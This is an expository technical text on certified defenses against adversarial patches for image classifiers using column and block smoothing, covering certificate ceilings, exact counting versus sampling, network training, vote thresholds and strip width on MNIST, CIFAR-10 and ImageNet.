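A researcher can measure certified accuracy at many patch sizes by running the network over the test images only once. For each correctly classified image, the researcher records the largest m for which the certificate holds. The certified accuracy for 5 by 5 patches is the share of all test images that are correctly classified and have a largest m of 5 or more. The same recorded values give the certified accuracy for 9 by 9 patches.

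### The ceiling

The margin is largest when all w votes go to one class. Then G = w, and the formula gives w/2 − s + 1. On CIFAR-10 with strips of width 4, this is 16 − 4 + 1 = 13 pixels. On ImageNet images 224 pixels wide, with the strips of width 19 that Salman and colleagues use, it is 112 − 19 + 1 = 94 pixels.

Only the class with index 0 can reach these numbers. Every other class has a rival with a lower index, even if that rival has no votes, and the term 1[c > c′] lowers the largest possible G to w − 1. When w is even, this reduces the maximum certifiable patch width by one pixel. In CIFAR-10, the airplane class, which has index 0, can therefore be certified against 13 by 13 patches, while the other nine classes can be certified only up to 12 by 12. The table gives the ceilings for classes other than the first.

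| Images | Ablation | Number of votes | Largest patch with a unanimous vote | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 pixels wide | column, width 2 | 28 | 12 × 12 | 18% |
| CIFAR-10, 32 pixels wide | column, width 4 | 32 | 12 × 12 | 14% |
| CIFAR-10, 32 pixels wide | block, width 12 | 1,024 | 11 × 11 | 12% |
| ImageNet, 224 pixels wide | column, width 19 | 224 | 93 × 93 | 17% |
| ImageNet, 224 pixels wide | block, width 75 | 50,176 | 84 × 84 | 14% |
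| ImageNet, 299 pixels wide | column, width 25 | 299 | 125 × 125 | 17% |

The block widths in the table are among the best that Levine and Feizi found for CIFAR-10 and Salman and colleagues found for ImageNet. For a given width s, blocks can in principle certify against larger patches than columns, because a patch can touch half the strips once m + s − 1 reaches w/2, but half the squares only once it reaches about 0.71w. In practice, the squares have to be several times as wide as the strips for the base classifier to recognize anything, which cancels the advantage.

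A column certificate can't cover a patch wider than half the image, whatever the strip width or base classifier, because such a patch touches more than half of the strips. If a patch touches 17 of 32 strips and the attacker controls all 17 votes, a rival class can get 17 votes while the original winner keeps 15. Certifying wider patches would require proving that the attacker can't fully control the touched votes, and that proof would have to use the network's internals.

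Zhou and colleagues (2025) confirmed the ceiling on ImageNet images 224 pixels wide, using strips of width 19 and patches of increasing size. For a 96 by 96 patch, the hit count is 96 + 19 − 1 = 114, so the required margin of 228 exceeds the 224 available votes. The base classifier was right on all 224 strips for 2,365 images, but comparing the winner with each rival could not certify any of them. These images make up less than 5% of the 50,000 in the validation set, so for most images the margin becomes too small at patch sizes well below the ceiling.

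A weaker guarantee is still possible beyond this point. In those 2,365 images, the patch cannot affect 110 of the votes, all of which go to the true class. To push the true class down to third place, the attacker would need to give two rivals at least 110 votes each, or 220 in total, but controls only 114. Zhou and colleagues therefore certified that the true class stays among the top two in all 2,365 images. This guarantee is useful for a system that shows the user several suggestions, but not for one that acts on a single answer.

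### "Simple counting arguments"

Levine and Feizi presented the method at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2020. None of the four reviewers found an error in the proofs, but they disagreed about whether the proofs were enough for a paper. The first wrote that "both theorems are simple counting arguments" and saw no technical contribution in them. This reviewer considered the step from random sampling to exact counting a side effect of having few enough strips to try them all. The second called both new ideas fairly straightforward and the novelty borderline, but raised the paper's score to 7 after the authors replied. The third listed the method's mathematical simplicity as its weakness, but added that it was "perhaps a plus rather than a minus".

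In their reply, Levine and Feizi agreed that the technique is relatively simple but pointed to its results. It had the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by a wide margin and was the first certified defense against patches to work at the scale of ImageNet. The area chair, who made the recommendation after reading the reviews, agreed with the critics that the idea is not technically deep, but accepted Levine and Feizi's argument, judging that "a simple approach that achieves strong results is worth publishing".

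The reviewers were right about the mathematics, since the proof consists only of counting overlaps and subtracting. But the proof is easy to reuse because it doesn't depend on how the network works. A year later, Salman and colleagues used the same guarantee with a different type of network casting the votes.

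## What exact counting gains over random sampling

Most forms of randomized smoothing have too many possible copies of an image to classify them all, so they estimate the vote from a sample. The estimate can be wrong, and the usual procedure also sets a stricter condition for a certificate than exact counting does. When Levine and Feizi compared sampled and exact column smoothing on CIFAR-10, the share of images certified was about 7 percentage points lower with sampling. Nearly all of that loss seems to come from the stricter condition.

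### How a sampled certificate works

Levine and Feizi's sampled versions follow a procedure by Cohen and colleagues. Adapted to ablations, it has four steps.

1. Draw a small number of random ablations, run the base classifier on them and take the class with the most votes as a guess at the leading class.
2. Draw a much larger set of new ablations and count the votes for that class.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on the class's true share, meaning its share of the votes over all possible ablations.
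4. Assume that every other vote goes to one rival. Issue a certificate if the class would keep more than half of the votes after losing every vote that a patch can touch. Otherwise, decline to certify.

The second step needs new ablations because a class can lead the first sample partly by luck, and reusing those votes would then exaggerate its true share. The third step uses the Clopper–Pearson confidence bound, which is roughly the smallest true share that could plausibly have produced the observed count. If 7,900 of 10,000 sampled ablations vote for "dog", the bound at 95% confidence is about 78.3%.

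The user chooses the confidence level. At 95%, the procedure overstates the true share in at most 5% of runs. Cohen and colleagues used 100 samples for the guess and 100,000 for the bound, with an error probability of 0.1%.

### Majority or runner-up

Write p_c for the true share of class c, which for columns is n_c / w. Apart from ties, the theorem for columns requires the leading class c to satisfy, for every rival c′,

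p_c − p_c′ ≥ 2Δ/w.

This is the runner-up condition. The sampling procedure measures only p_c, so it replaces the rival's share with the largest value it could have, 1 − p_c. The requirement then becomes

p_c > 0.5 + Δ/w.

With columns of width 4 and a 5 by 5 patch on CIFAR-10, Δ/w is 25%, so the majority condition requires the leading class to have more than 75% of the votes, however the other votes are divided.

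Cohen and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume a single rival because, in their experiments with noise, the votes that the leading class missed tended to go to one runner-up. The alternative is to estimate the rivals' shares as well. In their work on random pixel ablation, Levine and Feizi proved a certificate of each kind and used the majority version. They point out that the runner-up version needs simultaneous bounds on all classes, which can increase the estimation error when there are many.

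The runner-up condition can also be used with sampling, though. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, tested both conditions on CIFAR-10 with noise instead of ablations. The runner-up condition raised the average size of change the system could certify from 0.50 to 0.61. Voráček divided the error probability between two bounds, one for the leader and one for the runner-up.

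Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, reject this division and give a counterexample. They consider it safe to divide the error probability by the number of classes instead, but this loosens the bounds when there are many classes, such as the 1,000 in ImageNet. They therefore merge the unlikely classes into one group, which typically leaves three to five groups to bound. Their objection applies when the same sample is used both to pick the leading class and to estimate its probability. If a separate sample has already fixed the leader, two bounds are enough, because the most frequent rival has at least as many sampled votes as the true runner-up and therefore has an upper bound at least as high.

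### The comparison

Levine and Feizi measured the effect of sampling by testing three versions of column smoothing against 5 by 5 patches. The first drew columns at random, using 1,000 samples to pick the class and 10,000 to bound its share of the votes with 95% confidence. The second evaluated every column once and gave each column's vote to its top-scoring class. The third also evaluated every column, but a class received a vote only if its score reached the threshold θ = 0.3. The table shows each version's certified accuracy at its best strip width.

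| Dataset | Random columns, majority condition | All columns, top class votes | All columns, threshold of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50.38% (width 6) | 57.36% (width 4) | 58.08% (width 4) |
| MNIST | 16.32% (width 6) | 22.20% (width 6) | 53.22% (width 2) |

Exact counting alone adds 7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 6 on MNIST. The threshold adds less than one point on CIFAR-10 but 31 on MNIST, where many strips are entirely black.

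The threshold also depends on the runner-up condition, because an abstention counts as a vote for the rival under the majority condition. Suppose that, on an MNIST image with strips of width 2, 16 strips vote for "7", two vote for "1" and ten black strips abstain. The margin of 14 exceeds the 13 that the theorem requires, so the image gets a certificate. The majority condition would require at least 21 of the 28 votes for "7".

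### Where the gain comes from

Counting all columns instead of sampling them at random removes the estimation error and replaces the majority condition with the runner-up condition. Levine and Feizi don't separate these two effects, so the following calculation is not theirs, though it uses their CIFAR-10 setting of 32 columns, strips of width 4 and a 5 by 5 patch.

Suppose 20 columns vote for deer, four for horse, three for dog, three for cat and two for bird, and the patch can touch eight votes. If the attacker moves all eight from deer to horse, each has 12, and deer wins the tie because it has the lower index. No other class can do better, so the exact count certifies the prediction. The majority condition treats the 12 votes against deer as if they all went to one class. It requires a 75% share, and deer has 62.5%, so the prediction could not be certified this way even with unlimited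 samples.

The next table compares this vote with three others. The runner-up has a higher index than the leader in every row.

| Leader | Runner-up | Other classes | Exact counts, runner-up condition | Exact counts, majority condition | 10,000 samples, majority condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 8 | certificate | none | none |
| 20 | 12 | 0 | none | none | none |
| 24 | 8 | 0 | certificate | none | none in about 95% of runs |
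| 25 | 7 | 0 | certificate | certificate | certificate in almost every run |

The last two columns differ only by estimation error, which can make an image lose its certificate only if the leader's true share is barely above 75%. With 10,000 samples, the confidence bound lies about 0.7 percentage points below the observed share. The true share is always a multiple of 1/32, so the smallest share above 75% is 25 of the 32 votes, or 78.1%. Sampling would miss such an image in fewer than one run in a million. Sampled column smoothing therefore certifies almost exactly the same images as exact counting under the majority condition. If all versions used the same trained networks, the CIFAR-10 gain from exact counting comes almost entirely from the change of condition.

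The results for other strip widths fit this explanation. The gain shrinks steadily as the strips get wider.

| Strip width | Votes needed under the majority condition | Random columns | All columns, top class votes | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 of 32 | 38.16% | 50.94% | 12.8 |
| 2 | 23 of 32 | 41.98% | 53.40% | 11.4 |
| 4 | 25 of 32 | 49.56% | 57.36% | 7.8 |
| 6 | 27 of 32 | 50.38% | 55.70% | 5.3 |
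| 8 | 29 of 32 | 48.94% | 53.02% | 4.1 |
| 11 | 32 of 32 | 43.28% | 45.90% | 2.6 |

A narrow strip gives the base classifier little information, so the wrong votes probably scatter over several classes, which would make the single-rival assumption far too pessimistic. At width 11, the two conditions are nearly the same. The majority condition requires a unanimous vote, and the runner-up condition also holds for a vote of 31 to one if the single vote goes to a class with a higher index. Any sample from a unanimous vote is also unanimous, so estimation error accounts for none of the gain at this width, and the remaining 2.6 points must come from votes of 31 to one.

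Estimation error matters more when there are many ablations. On a CIFAR-10 image, a square block has 1,024 positions, so a loss of 0.7 percentage points equals about seven votes. Sampling would fail to certify many of the images that pass the majority condition by only a few votes.

### What the error probability means

Li and colleagues call a certification method probabilistic if it can certify a vulnerable image with some small, stated probability, and deterministic if it never does. Exact column and block smoothing are deterministic.

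With a probabilistic method, some of the certificates counted in a published certified accuracy may be false. Cohen and colleagues therefore call their figures "approximate" and give a formula for a lower bound on the true certified accuracy. For a certified accuracy of 50.38% on 5,000 images, with a 5% error probability per image, the formula gives a lower bound of only about 47.0%, at 95% confidence. With a 0.1% error probability, the bound would be about 50.2%. The 47.0% bound is pessimistic because a false certificate is likely only for images very close to the boundary.

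A sampled certificate also covers a slightly different classifier from the one in use. Levine and Feizi explain in their work on random pixel ablation that it applies to the class that would win over all possible ablations. The running system evaluates only a sample of them, so it needs a separate test for a clear winner and abstains if there isn't one. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, the system abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples and on 1% with 10,000. Cohen and colleagues also warn that an attacker could force the system to abstain, even within the certified range, by pushing the top two classes close to a tie. With exact counts, the certificate covers the answer the system returns, and the same image always gets the same answer.

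Exact counting removes the error probability but does not change the threat model, which covers only patches. When Levine and Feizi attacked 500 CIFAR-10 images with faint changes to every pixel, the column-smoothed classifier was somewhat less accurate than an undefended network.

### The cost in network runs

Column smoothing on CIFAR-10 needs 32 runs of the base classifier per image, while random pixel ablation needs 10,000 to 100,000. Levine and Feizi certified 5,000 CIFAR-10 images in 30.8 seconds on one graphics processor, or about 0.006 seconds per image. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per image on the same model of processor, though with a much deeper network.

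Voráček's method reduces the number of samples needed by checking the evidence as they come in and stopping once it is sufficient. In one set of CIFAR-10 tests with noise, it still needed between about 500 and 2,200 samples per image on average, many times more than the 32 column positions that exact counting evaluates.

Sampling is wasteful for columns because there are only 32 different strips. With the 11,000 samples in Levine and Feizi's comparison, the network classifies each strip about 340 times, and a deterministic network gives the same vote every time. The sampled version is a useful point of comparison, but there is no reason to deploy it.

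Random pixel ablation has too many possible ablations to count the votes exactly. There are 4 × 10⁷³ ways to keep 45 pixels of an MNIST image, and a machine that ran the network a billion times per second would need about 10⁵⁷ years to try them all. Exact counts would not have helped much against patches anyway, because with 25 random pixels kept on CIFAR-10, the runner-up condition would still require a margin of 93% of the votes.

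The savings also depend on the shape of the ablation. In Levine and Feizi's tests, block smoothing took 0.17 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, almost 30 times as long as column smoothing. On an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels, block smoothing takes 50,176 runs, one for each pixel where the block can start. A typical sampling procedure uses as many.

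## Training the voting classifier and setting its threshold

The theorems hold for any base classifier, but with a weak one the correct class rarely wins the vote by enough to certify the prediction. Three research groups trained a ResNet-50 on strips about 8.5% of the width of an ImageNet image and certified it against patches covering 2% of the image. Levine and Feizi reached a certified accuracy of 14%, and Salman and colleagues reached 18%. *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) reported 24%. All three groups used the same proof, so most of the ten-point gap must come from how they trained the network.

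### One strip at a time

Each training step gives the network a batch of ablated images and adjusts it to raise the score of the correct class, without any voting.

```
function TRAIN(network F, strip width s):
    for each pass through the training images:
        for each batch B of images:
            crop and flip the images in B at random
            i = random whole number from 0 to w - 1
            in every image of B, set all columns to BLANK
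                except i, i+1, ..., i+s-1, each taken modulo w
            adjust F to raise the score of each image's true class
        measure F on held-out images; keep the best version so far
```

Levine and Feizi draw one position for the whole batch, as they had in random pixel ablation, where they did so "for performance reasons". Salman and colleagues added the last line, which stops training at its best point.

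The same network classifies strips at every position. The proof would also hold with a separate network for each position, since it requires only that a given strip always produce the same vote. But that would mean training 32 networks for CIFAR-10 and 224 for ImageNet, and what one network learned about dogs at the left edge wouldn't help the others. A single network can infer a strip's position from the location of the blank pixels.

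Two implementation details are easy to get wrong. Random cropping and resizing should come before the blanking, as in Salman and colleagues' recipe, because resizing afterwards would change the strip's width. During training, a ResNet rescales its internal values using averages over the whole batch, but after training it must use stored averages. Otherwise a patch could shift the batch averages and so change the votes on strips it doesn't touch, which would invalidate the certificate.

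Levine and Feizi trained for 400 passes on MNIST, 350 on CIFAR-10 and 60 on ImageNet. On one graphics processor, training took about 1 hour for MNIST and 2.5 hours for CIFAR-10. Chiang and colleagues' interval method took 8.4 hours for MNIST and 15.4 hours for CIFAR-10 on the same hardware.

### Coding a blank pixel

Levine and Feizi wanted a blank pixel to be different from every real color and equally far from all of them. For a grey pixel with brightness v between 0 and 1, they give the network two numbers, v and 1 − v, so white is (1, 0) and black is (0, 1). A blank pixel is (0, 0), which no real pixel can match because its two numbers always add up to 1. Color images need six channels instead of three, so the network's first layer has to be larger.

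A special encoding for blank pixels turned out to be unnecessary. In their earlier work on random pixel ablation, Levine and Feizi also tried filling the blanks with the average pixel value of the training set. Clean accuracy fell only from 96.72% to 96.27% on MNIST and from 78.25% to 77.71% on CIFAR-10. They explain that the average is a grey that few real pixels have, so the network can still distinguish missing pixels from real ones. Salman and colleagues set blank pixels to zero and replicated the column smoothing results. Using zeros also makes it easy to start from a published network, since nearly all of these expect three color channels.

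Salman and colleagues tested zeros only on color images, though. MNIST digits are white on black, so a network couldn't distinguish a blank strip from missing pixels filled with zeros. The extra channel is a sensible precaution there.

Any fixed code for the blanked pixels keeps the certificate valid, but a code computed from the image being classified does not. If a defender filled the blanks with the image's average color, a patch would change that average and so change every ablation, including those it doesn't touch.

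### Starting from a pretrained network

A network trained on whole photographs needs further training before it can serve as the base classifier. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16-by-16-pixel squares of ImageNet pictures and recorded how a ResNet-50 responded. As more squares disappeared, its predictions shifted toward a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, apparently because it was classifying the pattern of black squares. With a quarter of the picture gone, its predictions had largely lost any connection to the content. Retraining the network with half of the squares blacked out removed most of this bias. Column smoothing hides more than 90% of the picture, so a network without such retraining would probably do even worse, and the same few classes would receive many votes whatever the picture shows.

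Salman and colleagues therefore began with published ImageNet networks and trained them on ablations for another 30 passes. For CIFAR-10, they blanked the 32 by 32 images before enlarging them to the networks' 224 by 224 input size, so the certificate still refers to patches on the original image. Pretraining mainly saved time. Their pretrained ResNet-18 reached 83.6% clean accuracy and 54.2% certified accuracy against 4 by 4 patches on CIFAR-10. This is slightly below the 83.9% and 56.2% they list for Levine and Feizi, who trained a ResNet-18 from scratch for more than ten times as many passes. Salman and colleagues consider pretraining especially necessary for vision transformers, described below, because these networks need a lot of data.

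The kind of pretraining can matter more. *VIP* (Li et al., 2022) started from a masked autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct the missing squares of a picture from the remaining ones. That task resembles classifying an ablation, and pretraining on it raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by about 2 points across patch sizes.

Chen and colleagues added reconstruction to the training. In the first stage, the network receives about 60% of the picture and learns to reconstruct the whole. In the second, it receives 30% and reconstructs the surrounding 60%. In the third, it receives only the final narrow strip and reconstructs the surrounding 30%. It learns to classify the image at the same time. With strips of width 19 and 32 by 32 patches, a large vision transformer without this training certified 28.7% of ImageNet images. One stage raised that to 38.0%, and all three raised it to 40.7%.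 They also changed the network to ignore blank areas, so reconstruction may not account for all of the gain.

### Overfitting to ablations

The network can overfit even though it trains on random strips rather than whole images. A CIFAR-10 image has only 32 strips, so over 350 passes the network trains on each one about 11 times, apart from random shifts and flips, and can memorize them.

A network can overfit even without repeated ablations. In their experiments with random pixels, Levine and Feizi kept 75 of the 1,024 pixels in each CIFAR-10 image, and the network almost certainly never saw the same selection twice. It still classified 99.33% of training ablations correctly but only 74.08% of test ablations, which they wrote surprised them. A larger network, ResNet-50, had nearly the same gap (99.09% and 75.22%).

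A network that has memorized its training strips casts more wrong votes on new images, and each vote that goes to the runner-up instead of the correct class reduces the margin by two. An image can lose its certificate this way long before the smoothed classifier mislabels it, so comparing training and held-out accuracy on single strips reveals overfitting earlier than the smoothed classifier's clean accuracy does.

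Salman and colleagues found that ResNets overfitted severely on ablations and that an earlier checkpoint from the same training run did much better. They report that stopping early raised the certified accuracy of Levine and Feizi's ResNet-50 on ImageNet by nearly 10 points. The gain in their main comparison is smaller, from 14.0% to 18.3% against 32 by 32 patches, while clean accuracy rose from 44.4% to 51.5%. Both comparisons show that Levine and Feizi's method could achieve higher certified accuracy on ImageNet with the same network than they originally reported.

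### When the network learns nothing

Very small ablations can leave the network with nothing to learn. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi tried squares 1, 2 and 3 pixels wide. When each square voted for its top-scoring class, clean and certified accuracy were both 10.80% at all three widths. This result would occur if the network cast every vote for the same digit on every image. Such a classifier is perfectly robust because its vote is always unanimous, but it is right only when the image shows that digit.

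When a class had to reach a minimum score to get a vote, the same three widths gave 9.76% clean accuracy and no certificates. Presumably no digit ever reached the minimum, so every count was zero and the tie went to digit 0, which has the lowest index.

A single bad training run is harder to notice. On CIFAR-10, top-class voting gave 39.5% clean accuracy with squares 3 pixels wide, 28.1% with squares 4 pixels wide, and 57.0% with squares 5 pixels wide. Larger squares contain more of the picture, so training probably went wrong at 4 pixels. Anyone who sees one setting fall far below its neighbors should retrain it before drawing conclusions about the method.

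### The choice of network

Salman and colleagues measured how much the type of network matters by comparing ResNets, which are convolutional networks, with vision transformers (ViTs) in three sizes, Tiny, Small and Base. They kept everything else fixed, using ImageNet pictures 224 pixels wide, strips 19 pixels wide and 32 by 32 pixel patches. These strips cover nearly the same share of the picture as Levine and Feizi's, which were 25 pixels wide on pictures 299 pixels wide. Chen and colleagues tested some of the same networks at the same strip width and patch size, but trained them differently.

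| Network | Parameters | Clean, Salman and colleagues | Certified | Clean, Chen and colleagues | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 12 million | 50.6% | 19.8% | | |
| ViT-Tiny | 5 million | 52.3% | 22.9% | | |
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 51.5% | 18.3% | 62.0% | 23.5% |
| ViT-Small | 22 million | 63.5% | 31.6% | 63.9% | 27.8% |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 126 million | 61.4% | 28.1% | | |
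| ResNeXt-101 | 89 million | | | 69.4% | 35.0% |
| ViT-Base | 86 million | 69.3% | 38.3% | 66.9% | 28.7% |

In Salman and colleagues' results, replacing a ResNet-50 with a ViT-Small of about the same size adds 12 points of clean accuracy and 13 points of certified accuracy. The ViT-Small is less than 4 points more accurate on whole pictures (79.7% against 76.1%), but it also loses less accuracy with column smoothing, about 16 points compared with about 25 for the ResNet-50.

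A convolutional network slides small filters over the entire image, including the blank part. Each layer combines information only from nearby points, so it takes many layers to relate the top of a strip to the bottom, and the filters also react to the artificial edges between the strip and the blank area. A vision transformer cuts the image into squares, usually 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers, called a token, that also records the square's position. In every layer, each token can use information from every other token. The network can also leave out the tokens of entirely blank squares, which makes it faster. An image 224 pixels wide has 196 squares, and a strip of width 19 touches 28 of them at most positions and 42 at the rest.

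Transformers have an advantage on ablations, but a poor training recipe can cancel it, as Chen and colleagues' results show. The certified accuracy of their ResNet-50 was 5 points higher than Salman and colleagues' was, but that of their ViT-Base was nearly 10 points lower. With their recipe, the convolutional ResNeXt-101 beat a ViT-Base of about the same size by 6 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that blank tokens harm an ordinary transformer's accuracy. But Salman and colleagues tested networks with and without the blank tokens and found almost no difference, so the cause is probably something else in the training. The best result at this width, Chen and colleagues' 40.7%, comes from a transformer with specialized training.

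### Votes by threshold

The simplest vote rule gives each strip's vote to the class with the highest score. Salman and colleagues use this rule, called top-1 voting. Levine and Feizi instead give a vote to every class whose score reaches a threshold θ. If F_c(x, i) is the network's score for class c on strip i of image x, then

f_c(x, i) = 1 if F_c(x, i) ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise.

The scores are softmax scores, which are positive and add up to 1 over all classes. Levine and Feizi call them logits in the main text, a term that usually means the raw numbers before this scaling, but they give the softmax definition in the appendix. If no class reaches θ, the network abstains on that strip. If several do, each gets a vote. At most three classes can reach θ = 0.3, and at most five can reach θ = 0.2. With ten classes, the highest score is always at least 0.1, so the network can abstain on MNIST and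 CIFAR-10 only if θ is above 0.1.

Under the threshold rule, one touched strip can add a vote to several rivals at once. The certificate still holds because the theorem compares the winner with one rival at a time, and each f_c is still 0 or 1, so a touched strip can't reduce that margin by more than two. In the earlier example, dog has 24 votes, cat has 5 and horse has 3, and a patch touches eight strips. The attacker could remove eight votes from dog and add eight to both cat and horse, but dog would still win with 16 votes to cat's 13 and horse's 11.

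Levine and Feizi hoped that allowing multiple votes per strip would help when there are many classes. A narrow strip of a dog photograph might not be enough to identify the breed, but the right breed might be among the top few on nearly every strip. If the right breed and a similar one both get a vote, the margin between them doesn't change, whereas top-1 voting would subtract one if the wrong breed were slightly ahead. But top-1 voting would also add one if the right breed were slightly ahead, and that gain is lost when both get a vote.

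### Empty strips on MNIST

Abstention greatly improves both certified and clean accuracy on MNIST. With columns of width 2 and 5 by 5 patches, Levine and Feizi certified 53.22% of images with θ = 0.3, compared with 19.22% with top-1 voting. Clean accuracy was 96.78% with the threshold and 72.80% with top-1 voting. The gap in clean accuracy is larger for squares of width 4, where θ = 0.2 gave 87.30% and top-1 voting gave 12.78%. The threshold plays no part in training, so the network had learned to recognize the digits, and the top-1 rule caused the low accuracy.

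The cause is the black background. Suppose an image shows a "3" whose ink spans 15 neighboring columns. Of the 28 strips of width 2, 16 contain some ink and 12 are entirely black. The black strips contain almost no information about the digit, but top-1 voting still counts one vote from each. The network tends to give the same answer to the same empty input, so these votes mostly go to one class. In the invented counts below, that class is "1", and the "3" is narrower, with ink in only 10 columns.

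| Image | Vote rule | Votes for "1" | Votes for "3" | Votes for "8" | Abstentions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide "3" | θ = 0.3 | 0 | 15 | 1 | 12 | correct, certificate |
| Wide "3" | top-1 | 12 | 15 | 1 | 0 | correct, no certificate |
| Narrow "3" | θ = 0.3 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 17 | correct, no certificate |
| Narrow "3" | top-1 | 17 | 10 | 1 | 0 | wrong |

A certificate here requires a margin of 12 votes, or 13 over a digit with a lower index. The wide "3" easily meets this when strips can abstain, but under top-1 voting the 12 empty strips reduce its margin to three. For the narrow "3", the empty strips outvote the strips with ink under top-1 voting.

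The value of θ matters much less than having a threshold at all. On an empty strip, the scores spread over ten digits, so none is likely to reach even 0.2. At width 2, thresholds of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 certify 51.46%, 53.22% and 52.34% of images.

### Color photographs

The threshold barely matters at the best strip width, because nearly every strip of a photograph contains some information, leaving few empty votes to suppress. At other settings it can lower certified accuracy, as these CIFAR-10 results against 5 by 5 patches show.

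| Ablation | θ = 0.2 | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.4 | Top-1 voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| column, width 4 | 56.62% | 58.08% | 57.12% | 57.36% |
| column, width 11 | 41.24% | 45.12% | 46.08% | 45.90% |
| square, width 5 | 37.72% | 35.74% | 29.20% | 39.64% |
| square, width 12 | 53.26% | 55.66% | 54.34% | 56.08% |

A high threshold hurts the small squares, probably because the network rarely gives any class a high score from 25 pixels and so abstains on squares where its top class was correct. Wide columns do worse with a low threshold because they need a margin of at least 30 out of 32 votes, so an image can lose its certificate if a second class scores 0.25 on a couple of columns. For squares, top-1 voting certified the most images at almost every width Levine and Feizi tried.

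On ImageNet, they tested four thresholds on 1,000 images, with columns of width 25 and 42 by 42 patches.

| θ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44.0% | 12.0% |
| 0.2 | 43.1% | 14.5% |
| 0.3 | 42.3% | 13.8% |
| 0.4 | 40.9% | 12.3% |

Clean accuracy is highest at the lowest threshold. With 1,000 classes, a score of 0.1 is a hundred times what an even split would give, so weak votes are useful evidence when added up over 299 strips. Those extra votes also help the runner-up, which makes certification harder, and certified accuracy peaks at θ = 0.2, only seven images ahead of θ = 0.3. The test did not include top-1 voting, so it doesn't show whether using a threshold helps on ImageNet.

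### Tuning θ

A NeurIPS reviewer of Levine and Feizi's paper complained that the threshold θ plays a "crucial role" but appears only under "Implementation Details". The criticism is fair for MNIST, where a defender who skipped the threshold would have concluded that column smoothing barely works. On color images, a defender can start with top-1 voting and treat θ as a refinement.

Tuning θ takes little compute because θ doesn't affect the network. A defender can run the network once on held-out images, store the scores for every strip, and recount the votes for each candidate threshold. The candidates should include top-1 voting. The best choice is usually the one with the highest certified accuracy for the patch size that matters, unless it lowers clean accuracy too much. Each strip width needs its own search, since the best threshold for wide columns on CIFAR-10 was not the best for narrow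 ones.

The final result can't come from the images used for tuning, because picking the best of several settings favors one that did well on those images by chance. Levine and Feizi's certified accuracy fell from 53.22% on their tuning images to 52.44% on separate test images for MNIST, from 58.08% to 57.58% for CIFAR-10 and from 14.5% to 13.9% for ImageNet. The same rule applies to early stopping, which is also a form of tuning.

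The threshold θ must also stay the same for every image. The theorem doesn't cover trying several values on each image and keeping the one that gives the widest margin, because a patch could change which θ is chosen, and that would change the votes on strips the patch never touched.

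## Choosing the strip width

A defender can try another threshold just by recounting stored scores, but changing the strip width requires rerunning the network on new strips and often retraining it. It therefore helps to know roughly which widths work well and how much a poor choice hurts performance.

### What an extra pixel costs

A wider strip shows the base classifier more of the image, so more of its votes go to the correct class. But the required margin for an m by m patch and strips of width s is 2(m + s − 1), so each extra pixel of width raises it by two votes. More generally, Li et al. note that masking more of the image reduces the number of classifiers a patch can influence but makes each classifier less accurate. A similar trade-off exists in defenses that don't blank out pixels. *PatchCURE* (2023) notes that in networks where each internal feature depends on only a small region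 of the image, larger regions can improve accuracy but may weaken the certificates.

On a CIFAR-10 image, widening the strips by one pixel raises the vote margin needed for a certificate. The image makes up for this if one of its 32 strips switches from the runner-up to the correct class, or if two switch from other classes. An image with a unanimous vote has no votes left to gain, so each extra pixel only makes it harder to certify. As strips get wider, more images reach a unanimous vote, and certified accuracy eventually has to fall.

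### The CIFAR-10 results

Levine and Feizi tried every column width from 1 to 11 on CIFAR-10. The table below shows the results for 5 by 5 patches and θ = 0.3 on their 5,000 tuning images. Its last column is certified accuracy divided by clean accuracy, the share of correctly classified images that also get a certificate.

| Width s | Required margin, out of 32 votes | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified share of correct images |
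|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 72.58% | 50.94% | 70% |
| 2 | 12 | 77.70% | 54.14% | 70% |
| 3 | 14 | 81.74% | 56.76% | 69% |
| 4 | 16 | 84.04% | 58.08% | 69% |
| 5 | 18 | 85.66% | 56.08% | 65% |
| 6 | 20 | 87.90% | 56.26% | 64% |
| 7 | 22 | 89.48% | 54.36% | 61% |
| 8 | 24 | 90.68% | 52.90% | 58% |
| 9 | 26 | 91.30% | 49.96% | 55% |
| 10 | 28 | 91.74% | 49.00% | 53% |
| 11 | 30 | 92.26% | 45.12% | 49% |

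Clean accuracy rises with strip width throughout the table, but by less and less. Up to width 4, the share of correctly classified images that are certified barely changes, so the votes improve about as fast as the required margin grows. Certified accuracy therefore rises along with clean accuracy. After width 4, the required margin grows faster than the votes improve. At width 11, the winning class must lead by 30 of 32 votes, so an image loses its certificate if two strips vote for the runner-up.

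The table stops at 11 because wider strips could certify nothing but airplanes, the class that wins every tie.

The peak at width 4 is real, since width 4 also came first with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.4 and with top-1 voting. But it is shallow, because widths 3 to 6 are all within about two points of each other, so a defender who picked width 3 or 6 would lose little. A certified accuracy measured on 5,000 images has a standard error of about 0.7 points, and random differences between training runs add to that, which is probably why width 6 scores slightly higher than width 5.

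### Reading the table for two users

Width 4 gives better certified and clean accuracy than any smaller width, and width 6 is better than width 5 on both measures. Widths below 4 and width 5 are therefore poor choices, even for a user willing to give up some certified accuracy for better clean accuracy.

The first user should choose width 4. For the second user, width 6 gains 3.9 points of clean accuracy over width 4 and loses 1.8 points of certified accuracy, which looks worthwhile. Width 8 gains 6.6 points over width 4 and loses 5.2. Width 11 adds only 1.6 points of clean accuracy over width 8 and loses 7.8 points of certified accuracy, so few users would want it.

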